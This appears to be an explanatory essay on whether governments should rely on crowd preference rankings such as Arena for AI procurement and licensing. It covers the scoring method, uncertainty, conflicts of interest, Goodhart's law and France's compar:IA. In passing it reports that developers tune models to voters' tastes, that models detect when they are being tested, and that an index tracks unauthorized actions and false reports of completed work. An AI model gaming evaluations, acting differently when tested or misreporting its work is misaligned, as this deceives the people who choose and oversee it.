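# Should regulators and public buyers rely on crowd preference rankings of AI models?

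## How head-to-head rankings of AI models are made

A crowd preference ranking orders AI models by how many people judge their answers. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In each comparison, a person sees two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A statistical formula converts these results into one score per model, and the ranking lists the models from highest score to lowest.

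The older way to compare models is the fixed benchmark, a test with a set list of questions and a scoring rule. Benchmarks are inexpensive, and anyone can rerun them. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the questions can leak into models' training data, and that much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a poem or a travel plan, has no answer key. They therefore asked the public to compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one out of ten, because people can choose between two answers without sharing a marking scheme.

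Their site, now the largest of its kind, was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026, and is now called Arena. Other sites, including Artificial Analysis and DesignArena, work in much the same way (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026). Earlier projects tried the method on code completion and scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) extends it to data-science reports. The French government also runs a ranking.

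### From prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt of their own choosing, and two models answer side by side, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models until they prefer one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a version of the site with four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and draws new models for the next prompt.

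The anonymity matters because people's opinions about companies could influence their votes. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count. An answer sometimes reveals which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained a model's or a company's name. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, on the theory that they are voting more or less at random.

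Arena now also collects votes from people using its ordinary chat with a single model. In March 2026, it began converting 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes have counted since 12 May 2026. They brought in longer and harder prompts, but also two biases. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores.

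### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, gets around this by giving each competitor a single number and choosing the numbers so that the difference between any two of them predicts how often one beats the other. Arena puts these scores on a scale borrowed from chess. If A has score a and B has score b, then

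P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91% chance.

The formula also runs backwards, from votes to scores. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 decisive votes, meaning votes that name a winner. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5, which comes to about 70 points. Now suppose B also beats C by 60 to 40. That puts C another 70 points down, about 141 below A, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time. (The shortcut is to multiply the odds: 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25, and 2.25 out of 3.25 is 69%.)

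The method can produce that last figure without anyone comparing A with C, which is a large part of its appeal. Arena's text ranking included 427 models in November 2026, or 90,951 possible pairs. Users never compared many of those pairs, because one model was removed from the site before the other was added.

But the 69% is a prediction that assumes one score per model is enough to predict its win rates. If voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A (perhaps because each pair drew different kinds of prompts), no three scores could reproduce that pattern, and the fitted scores would be a compromise between the three results. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that real win rates need not follow the formula, and they chose a method of computing error margins that stays valid in large samples even when the rates don't.

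A computer fits all the scores at once, searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. A vote between models B and C can change model A's score, because A's score depends on how strong its past opponents are.

Head-to-head rankings usually code a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* does with a set of such votes. Including ties pulls the scores closer together. When Arena leaves them out, its top model's score rises from 1,526 points to 1,550, and its lead over tenth place grows from 29 points to 36. A win rate calculated from the ordinary published scores therefore counts each tie as half a win.

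News reports often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system, and Arena did once publish Elo scores. The two are close relatives. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving, while the Bradley-Terry model counts every vote equally, whenever it came in. As Fleisig and colleagues point out, Arena's current method treats each model as unchanging and merely stretches the Bradley-Terry scores to Elo's range. (Research papers tend to write the formula with natural logarithms. One unit there is about 174 points on the chess-style scale.)

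### What a score of 1,500 means

A model's rating means nothing on its own, because the formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings, a − b. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction the same. Chiang and colleagues set one model's rating at zero and measured the others relative to it.

Score differences are meaningful, but they are often smaller than the rankings suggest. In Arena's table of 18 November 2026, the leader had 1,526 points and the tenth model had 1,497. By the formula, the leader should win about 54% of their matchups, counting a tie as half a win. The model in 301st place had 1,288 points but should still win about a fifth of its matchups with the leader.

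Since scores are purely relative, they can't show whether people found the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change over the period. In all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet across the unchanged pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so looking only at which model was ahead would not have revealed the change. The same voters grew harsher over time, and new voters started with higher standards than earlier ones had, so the most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised expectations.

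### How certain the scores and places are

A result of 60 to 40 from 100 voters could easily have been 55 to 45 with a different hundred. A confidence interval estimates how much this kind of chance could affect a result. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's rankings, computes 95% intervals. If Arena could collect its votes again many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true score, which is the score that endless votes from the same crowd would produce. For the 60-to-40 example, a standard calculation puts the gap between the two models' scores at about 3 to 144 points, so 100 votes leave the size of the gap very uncertain.

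More votes narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many. In the 18 November table, a model with 819 votes had a margin of ±21 points. The leader, a recent arrival with 4,273 votes, had a margin of ±10, and a model with 153,897 votes had a margin of ±2.

Uncertain scores make for uncertain places. Since November 2025 Arena has printed a rank interval beside each model (its own term is "rank spread"), which is the range of places the model could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand:

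- For the best place, count the models whose entire confidence interval lies above this model's interval, and add one.
- For the worst place, count the other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of this model's interval, and add one.

The leader on 18 November had an interval of 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval was entirely above this one, so the leader's best possible rank was first. Two other models had intervals that extended above 1,516, one to 1,527 and the other to 1,517, so its worst possible rank was third.

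Further down the table, the rank intervals get wide. The model with 819 votes stood 265th, with an interval from 225th to 295th. Even the model with 153,897 votes and a margin of only 2 points could have held any place from 130th to 158th, because scores in the middle of the table are so close that a few points cover dozens of places.

The ranking that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024 gave each model only its best plausible place, so several models could share first place. An announcement from that period that a model "ranked first" may therefore mean joint first. Under the same rule, three models would have shared first place on 18 November 2026.

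### How the site chooses who meets whom

The visitor writes the prompt, and the site picks the two models. Picking pairs at random would waste votes on mismatches, where the likely winner is already clear. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, the more one extra vote would reduce the uncertainty about a pair, the more likely the site was to pick it. This favours close contests and pairs with few votes so far.

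Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation. Estimating the win rates between pairs to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random drawing. The rule helped less with the scores themselves, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. Because the rule draws some pairs far more often than others, the researchers also weighted each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of being drawn, which keeps the frequently drawn pairs from dominating the scores.

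Arena changed the weights as models joined and left the site, according to Chen and colleagues. The models in the table have received anywhere from 819 to 194,909 votes.

### From Berkeley project to company

Arena started as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, and began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. In September 2024 LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, gave it a separate website to make it more independent, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the Berkeley researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

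The company dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026 and became Arena. At the time, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June, the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors, and users had cast over 82 million votes in total, according to *$100M in eight months* by Anastasios Angelopoulos, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The site is free to use, and the company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

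Arena's *How It Works* lists separate rankings for text, web search, documents, web development, and making or editing images and video, among others. When people refer to "the Arena ranking", they usually mean the text ranking. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November used 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 1,527 points.

The text ranking includes narrower lists, eight of which Arena introduced by occupation in November 2025. The "Legal & Government" list groups prompts by subject, and the people voting on them need not be lawyers or officials, although the name sounds made for a public buyer. In the list for software and IT, Arena (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1,549 points. A score describes a model's position relative to the other models on the same list, so this score doesn't show that the model is 22 points better at software than at everything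 else.

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks with many steps, using signals such as whether the user downloads the finished file or has to try again. The Alignment Index, from October 2026, tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports of completed work. Neither is a crowd preference ranking as defined above, so evidence that votes are reliable or unreliable doesn't automatically apply to them.

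### Procurement, licensing and thresholds

A crowd preference ranking might serve as evidence in three kinds of official decision. In procurement, a public body buys a model, or a service built on one, and has to choose between suppliers on grounds it can defend. In licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission to offer a model at all, or to offer it for a sensitive purpose such as medical advice. Threshold rules set which models a law covers. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model. A capability threshold is based on how well the model performs, and a ranking score is one conceivable measure of that.

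In any of these, officials could give the ranking a small role or a large one. Screening use means consulting it only to decide which models to examine further, while decisive use means letting it settle the outcome or add points towards it. Suppose a tax office wants a chatbot to help answer letters from the public. If it looks through Arena's top thirty for candidates and then tries them on its own letters, that is screening use. If it awards each bid up to 10 points out of 100 for its place in the ranking, that is decisive use, because those points can determine the winner in a close contest.

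A ranking used only to screen models can still decide the outcome for some of them. If a tax office considers only the top thirty models, it rejects the model in 31st place on rank alone.

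## The case for counting crowd rankings as official evidence

Most of the case for trusting crowd preference rankings comes from Arena's founders, chiefly Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who were speaking to AI developers and the public. No regulator or purchasing authority appears to have called for decisive use of a ranking. NIST, the US standards agency, lists an item about the method on its website, *Evaluating Large Language Models with Chatbot Arena and LLM-as-a-Judge*, but this does not amount to recommending the method to buyers. Still, the founders' argument applies readily to government, since an agency choosing a model needs some evidence of quality, and they hold that votes from real users are better evidence than test scores.

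### Fixed tests wear out

The argument starts from the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Their questions can leak into training data, and even without leaks, models soon get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that the best models went from about 60% of the human level to nearly 100% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. An agency that had used that test in a two-year tender could have ended up with several bidders scoring full marks.

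Quinn compares building models for benchmark scores to teaching to the test (*In The Arena*, a profile published by one of Arena's investors). A newer complaint, from Arena's October 2026 funding announcement, is that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested (quoted in IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

Arena's remedy is to let users supply the prompts. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured how new those prompts were in 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. Software scored how similar each prompt was to earlier ones, and the analysts chose a cutoff for duplicates by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match from any previous day. Many of the rest were greetings or well-known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared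 in popular benchmarks.

The prompts were varied, too. Chiang and colleagues sorted an earlier set into 600 topics, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. But some topics were much better than others at separating strong models from weak ones. When another AI model judged the answers, GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70b on 97% of sampled prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about films.

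A ranking also has no maximum score, so a better model can always move ahead of the current leader. The leaders can still score close together. Stanford HAI found the best models of four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026, a gap so small that voters would prefer either of two models about equally often.

### Blind votes from the people served

A well-known company name may influence officials. Chen and colleagues point out that Arena keeps reputation out of the vote by hiding the names. Voters therefore judge a small firm's model on the same terms as Google's, which should appeal to an agency that must treat bidders equally.

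The founders also think the people who use AI should judge it. Angelopoulos said in Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* (2026) that to measure AI's real utility, "we need to put it in the hands of real users". Arena tells visitors that the best evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". By this reasoning, people who receive the tax office's letters know better than any specialist whether they understood them.

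Experts often disagree with each other as well. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by AI models. When at least two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The paper regards this as meaningful consensus, in line with earlier studies, but agreement this low makes expert judgment a weak standard for assessing the public's votes. Using AI models as judges is cheaper, but Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

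Even if the people served are the right judges, Arena's voters may be different people. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

### Checking the crowd against experts

None of this helps if people vote carelessly. Chiang and colleagues tested for that in their 2024 paper, using 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, and two weaker ones. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

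| Models compared | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no right answer. The crowd's extra disagreement with the experts came mostly from voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

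These figures are less impressive than they look, because the contests were so one-sided. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the time with the crowd and 89.4% with the first expert. Two people who picked at random in those proportions, without reading a word, would both choose GPT-4-Turbo 72.6% of the time (0.812 × 0.894) and both choose Llama another 2.0% (0.188 × 0.106). That makes 74.6% agreement by chance, and the crowd and the expert actually managed 72.8%. For the other three pairings of crowd and expert, chance gives 67% to 73%, and the real figures were 5 to 12 points higher. (The calculation ignores ties, which would lower the chance figures somewhat.)

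Arena's defenders could reply that a ranking doesn't need every vote to be right. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and the crowd shares their taste, except that one voter in five clicks at random. A's win rate drops to 58%, which still puts it ahead. Random mistakes shrink the gap between two models, and only mistakes that tend to favor the same model can reverse their order. The 2024 results are consistent with this. The crowd and the experts all put GPT-4-Turbo first in both contests, and the crowd did so by smaller margins.

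But the study included no close contests, so it couldn't show whether the crowd gets them right, and close contests decide the top places. It also didn't test safety. Chiang and colleagues warned that prompts typed into a chat site might not resemble specialised work or the work models do inside real products.

Later tests on other voting sites are more encouraging. *BigCodeArena* (2025) ranks models on writing computer code and lets voters run the programs before choosing. Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, judged 470 of its comparisons again and agreed with the original voters about as well as with each other. They agreed with the voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 and 0.72 between the voters and the two experts,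 and 0.67 between the experts.

*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) asked people to compare animations of moving dots meant to look like a living body in motion. The crowd agreed with experts on 84% to 89% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on about 95%. In one fairly close contest, the crowd chose OpenAI's o3 over Qwen3-32B 62% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement on only about 53% of comparisons there, so the crowd clearly saw much of what the experts saw.

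In both of these tests, though, voters could see whether the result worked. Someone reading a chatbot's letter about tax can tell whether it is clear, but usually not whether it gets the law right.

### Open to audit, and free

A losing bidder may challenge a public purchase, so an agency needs evidence it can explain. Angelopoulos told Quinn that anyone on the internet can look up how Arena calculates its ranking. LMArena published the code in December 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. LMArena (2025) had already released 140,000 conversations from the text ranking, and in April 2026 Arena released the full history of its published rankings. LMArena says open data lets the community verify models' performance independently.

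An official with a laptop and some programming skill could compute a ranking from the 2025 votes, but checking the current ranking is harder. The 2025 release equals about 1.5% of the 9.2 million votes behind the November 2026 text ranking, and the historical data contains scores without the votes that produced them. The published code also starts from a finished set of votes, because LMArena separated the calculation from the steps that prepare the data. Outsiders can therefore use these releases to check Arena's arithmetic, but they have to trust Arena about which votes it counted.

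Anyone can read the ranking for free, and a small agency could hardly produce its own. In the table of 18 November 2026, the leader's score rested on 4,273 votes. An agency's staff would need between 214 and 356 hours to judge that many comparisons at three to five minutes each, the pace of the experts in the 2024 study. However, the staff could learn a good deal from a trial on a few dozen of their own letters, which would test the models on the work the agency wants done.

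### Policy analysts already use the scores

Arena's scores already inform debates about national policy. A Stanford HAI report used them to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI. In March 2026 the best US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report described this 39-point difference as 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". It also used Arena scores to compare closed models with those whose weights anyone can download.

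News outlets repeated the finding. Fortune (2026) cited Arena scores to report that China had nearly caught up, and The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% directly with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. That comparison is invalid because only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave those differences unchanged but reduce the 2.7% to 1.6%. The 39-point gap means that voters can be expected to prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

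The conclusion holds up better than the percentage. Arena (2026) reported in May that the US lead had fallen from 278 points to 29 in three years. In terms of votes, the top American model went from winning about 83% of the time to about 54%. The two organisations do disagree about one part of the story. Stanford HAI writes that China's DeepSeek briefly overtook the top US systems on Arena in early 2025, while Arena says the US has never lost first place. (Stanford HAI's own figures for that February put DeepSeek five points behind.)

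Supporters of official use can fairly argue that all this shows serious analysts find the scores informative. But it is a weak precedent for basing official decisions on them, because errors in analysts' reports matter much less, and no company loses a contract if Stanford HAI gets the gap wrong by 20 points.

### Does being hard to memorise make a ranking hard to game?

Arena says its constant supply of new data "helps prevent" gaming, which it defines as training on the benchmark to get a high score. Fresh prompts do protect against memorised answers, since a developer can't train a model on the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. But voters' tastes may stay much the same even though the questions change every day. If voters tend to like a confident tone, for instance, a developer can train a model to sound confident about everything.

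Arena's own research suggests that training on votes can raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena described a method that combined 5 million of its users' votes with scoring against written criteria and lifted an image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. Most prompts on a live ranking are new, so memorised answers can't explain much of the rise. Critics had argued in 2025 that training on Arena data raised a model's results, and Arena objected that their experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. Arena's own result came from live voting by people, though on images rather than text. Mark Zuckerberg said it was "relatively easy" for Meta to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could rank near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025).

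Arena also argues that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. This argument is sound, because a model that scored high through a lucky run of votes will slip back as more come in. But a model trained to suit the voters' tastes will keep winning, since the next voters have similar tastes.

Whether training a model on crowd votes counts as gaming depends on what the buyer wants. In its reply to the critics, Arena said that any sizeable rise in score must come from "substantial model improvements". A model trained this way has improved for a buyer who wants pictures that people like, but for a tax office that needs correct answers, it has improved only if voters reward correct answers.

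## The case for keeping crowd rankings out of official decisions

Arena's critics have mostly asked for a better ranking, and few have written about what governments should do with it. The case against official use rests instead on ordinary principles of public administration: officials should be able to give reasons for their decisions, and nobody who supplies the evidence should profit from the result. Someone can accept that the votes are honest and the arithmetic is correct and still hold this view.

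### Votes without reasons

When a public body marks bids, its evaluators usually write down their reasons for each mark, and a losing bidder can dispute those reasons. Arena voters click a button without giving a reason. Suppose the tax office awards up to 10 points for rank, and a bidder who got 4 asks why. The office can only say that several thousand voters tended to prefer other models. It can't tell the bidder which of the model's answers were at fault, or whether any of them contained an error.

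Arena's voters have no duty to the regulator or public buyer using their rankings. A tender evaluator normally has to declare any interest in a bidder, but Arena's voters are anonymous. Most are just trying out chatbots and have no idea that a contract could depend on their votes.

Voters don't give reasons either, and few people think that makes elections illegitimate. But the law defines who may vote, and those voters live under the government they choose. Arena's users are spread around the world, so few of them will receive letters from this tax office.

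### Rules that one company can change

Arena decides how votes turn into ranks, and it often revises the details. Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 includes these changes:

- In July 2025, it revised how it weights frequently and rarely drawn pairs of models, which widened the confidence intervals and created more ties.
- In October 2025, it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes.
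- In January 2026, it rebuilt its vote filters and noted that models with few votes might see larger swings in their scores.
- In May 2026, it began counting votes from converted chat sessions on the day it announced the change. It planned to add similar votes from the previous two months over the following weeks.

Arena usually explains its changes, and its reasons are usually sensible, but it tends to announce a change on the day it takes effect or later. A company with a bid under review in May 2026 could have seen its score move, though probably only slightly, without changing its model. Some announcements are also very brief. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four rankings using only votes cast since 1 July. The announcement doesn't say why the earlier votes were dropped, though there may have been a good reason.

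Even a change in presentation can affect the outcome of a tender. When Arena introduced rank intervals in November 2025, it also stopped letting models share a place in the main column. The scores stayed the same, but a model that had been joint first could now be third. If a tender issued that October had offered full marks for first place, a bidder could have lost points because of the new format. Arena thanked community members for suggesting the change, but it had no obligation to follow their suggestion.

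A tender could name a date and use the ranking as it stood that day. That would stop the rules from changing midway, but it would also lock in any mistakes in the ranking.

Arena's changelog describes no procedure for a developer to contest a score it thinks is wrong. The changelog does show that Arena makes corrections. In August 2026, for example, Arena switched the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from versions hosted by an outside company to versions on the models' own service. A developer can presumably ask for a similar correction, but Arena would be judging its own work.

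The publisher of a private ranking doesn't owe AI developers an appeal, just as a newspaper doesn't owe a restaurant an appeal against a bad review. But if a tax office buying an AI model deducted points from a bid because of the ranking, the bidder could reasonably expect a hearing. The office couldn't provide much of one, because it doesn't hold the votes and can't check which ones Arena left out.

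### Arena's customers and investors

Arena earns its money from some of the companies it ranks. When the project became a company in April 2025, its founders wrote that they hadn't "fully worked out the business model", but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations (LMArena). In September 2025 they launched their paid service, AI Evaluations. LMArena says customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with the site's users, samples of those users' feedback, and guaranteed delivery times.

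The service's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this income isn't guaranteed to continue. The research firm Sacra notes that revenue rises with the number of comparisons, votes and prompts a customer runs. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more models.

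Investors have put $450 million into the company in three rounds. LMArena (2025) announced the first and LMArena (2026) the second. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the second round valued the company at nearly three times its valuation in the first. IT之家 reported the third, which Arena announced on 8 October 2026.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
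|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

UC Investments manages the University of California's money, so a California agency that used the ranking would be relying on a company that the state's own university had invested in. Other investors in the October round included Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

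Developers fund Arena by paying it fees. Its announced investors don't include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, though the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* might suggest that the big developers own part of it. Arena does have indirect ties to two of them through its investors. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

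LMArena replies that developers can pay for analysis, but that money doesn't affect the public ranking. It says that votes decide the outcome and that only publicly released models are ranked. It promised to keep the ranking free and to judge every publicly released model by the same method, "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to reserve a sizeable share of comparisons for public and open-source models, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions.

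Arena also has a commercial reason to keep these promises. As McKay observed when the company was founded, its credibility is its most valuable asset. Developers advertise their ranks because people trust them, and a ranking that favoured one customer would anger the others. This incentive protects large developers better than it protects a small one that buys nothing from Arena. Competition also offers only limited protection. A rival voting site, Yupp, closed in March 2026, and The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left, though Artificial Analysis and DesignArena still run similar votes.

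A public body has reason to worry about Arena's conflict of interest, even though no evidence appears to have emerged that Arena changed a score for a paying customer. If one of the tax office's evaluators had earned consulting fees from a bidder, the office would normally replace that evaluator without first proving bias, because bias is hard to detect from outside. People have long made the same objection to credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate.

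Arena's rankings could become biased without anyone falsifying votes. The company regularly has to decide which votes to filter out and when a change takes effect, and several answers may be defensible. Someone who knows which answer would please the largest customers could lean towards it without noticing. When Arena changed one of its Agent Arena measures in October 2026, it wrote that it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand why (Arena), which shows that the people setting the method have customers in mind.

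When it announced the October funding, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and said it was starting to take on that role (IT之家). An opponent of official use could agree that the role needs filling but want it filled by a body that developers don't pay.

### From votes to fitness for a task

Even if Arena solved these problems by giving up its fees and setting up an appeals panel, its ranking would still measure something different from what officials need to know. Arena says the ranking is designed to show which models "people genuinely prefer". The tax office wants to know which model will answer taxpayers' letters correctly and clearly. To choose a model by its rank, the office has to assume that the models people prefer are better in general, and that models that are better in general are better at tax letters.

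Each assumption may be roughly true, but the errors add up. Suppose the correlation between preference scores and general quality is 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose the correlation between general quality and performance on tax letters is also 0.7. If the score tells you nothing about tax letters beyond what it tells you about general quality, you multiply the two:

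0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Squaring that shows that the score accounts for about 24% of the variation in tax-letter performance. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how two fairly good proxies can combine into a weak one.

A licensing authority cares about risk, and a more capable model may be safer because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous because it can help with more harmful tasks. The same high score could count in a model's favour in a tender and against it under a capability threshold.

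### What happens when the score becomes a target

The correlations may also weaken once officials start to rely on them. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that long-standing statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when governments tried to use them for control. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

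Suppose a month of engineering adds 10 points to a model's score if spent on accuracy and 25 if spent on a friendlier tone. A company that mainly wants satisfied customers will probably do some of both, but one that needs 20 more points before a tender closes will work on tone. That raises its score without improving its accuracy, which makes the score a weaker measure of accuracy. If enough developers did this to cut the first correlation from 0.7 to 0.4, the score would account for only about 8% of the variation in tax-letter performance.

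Arena sells a service that helps developers find out what voters like. LMArena explained that AI labs "need actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Elsewhere, it told its users that developers learn from them which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for training (The Next Web). There's nothing wrong with selling this to someone who wants to build a more pleasant chatbot, but it means the company that runs the rankings also sells help with scoring higher on them.

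One objection is that a few government contracts might not add much pressure to a score that is already a target. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web, and the ranking influences funding decisions, according to a summary of the TechCrunch article.

Using crowd rankings in official decisions could make the consequences of their flaws worse. If a ranking becomes less informative, a reader can stop trusting it, but an official may have to follow a tender rule or a regulation until someone amends it. Fixed cut-offs also give a few points an importance they don't have in the press. A developer whose model ranks 31st has little to advertise even if it gains two points, but if a tax office considers only the top thirty models, those points could win it a contract.

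Official use would also make it harder for Arena to counter gaming. A ranking site can respond to gaming by changing its filters or formula, which works best when done quickly and without warning. But bidders and licence applicants need stable rules and advance notice of changes. Arena would have trouble providing these while still making the unannounced changes that help keep a voting site usable.

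Goodhart's law applies to every test, including any the tax office might write itself. The damage depends on how far the measure is from the goal. If the office tests bidders on letters they haven't seen, about the best way to prepare is to build a model that answers tax letters well, which is what the office wants.

### Repairing the ranking or excluding it

Critics of Arena don't necessarily want officials to ignore it. In 2025, Willison summarised complaints from researchers, including that Arena had silently removed 205 of 243 public models. Those researchers recommended reforms. They were mainly concerned with fair treatment of developers and sound research, and someone could share all their concerns and still be happy to see a reformed ranking used in a tender.

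Reforms could address much of the case against official use. Arena could give a month's notice of changes and let an outside panel hear complaints. A foundation or a government could pay for the ranking instead of the developers. But voters would still give no reasons for their choices, and even a ranking with perfect procedures would still measure what its voters like. The case for excluding rankings altogether has to rest mainly on these two points.

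Supporters of excluding crowd rankings also have to decide how far the exclusion goes. A strict version would bar officials from using rankings even to draw up a shortlist, since that can also reject a model on rank alone. This would be hard to enforce because officials see rankings in the news and in developers' advertising. An official who knows which model ranks first may favor its bid without recording why, and a losing bidder would find that harder to challenge than a written rule.

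## The case for limited use or a publicly run ranking

An official who finds both of these positions too strong can take a middle one, using a crowd ranking to find candidates or learn what users like, but never to decide who gets a contract or a licence. A compatible proposal is for a public body to run the ranking, so that officials needn't depend on a company that AI developers pay. The two proposals are separate, since a ministry could use Arena cautiously without running its own ranking, or run its own and trust it too much.

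The practical argument for shortlisting from a ranking is that a buyer who has heard of three or four chatbots will probably invite only those companies to bid, while a ranking lists dozens more. The tax office could let any supplier below the cut ask for a place in the trial based on other evidence, so that it rejects no one on rank alone. The ranking would then add candidates without removing any, though the office would have to run a few more trials.

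Using a ranking as evidence of satisfaction is harder to defend. Suppose a tax office is choosing between two models that get the law right equally often. It should prefer the one whose letters people find easier to read. Votes are evidence of that, but Arena's voters weren't reading tax letters. The office would learn more by borrowing Arena's method and asking a panel of taxpayers to choose between pairs of unlabelled letters. A 60 to 40 split among 100 votes, not counting ties, would be just enough to show that one model was ahead.

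### How compar:IA works

France has tried the second proposal. Its Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the directorate in charge of the state's digital strategy, run a free voting site called compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. The team describes the site in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to collect French text for training language models without infringing copyright, because French made up only 0.16% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2. The ranking was a by-product that came a year later.

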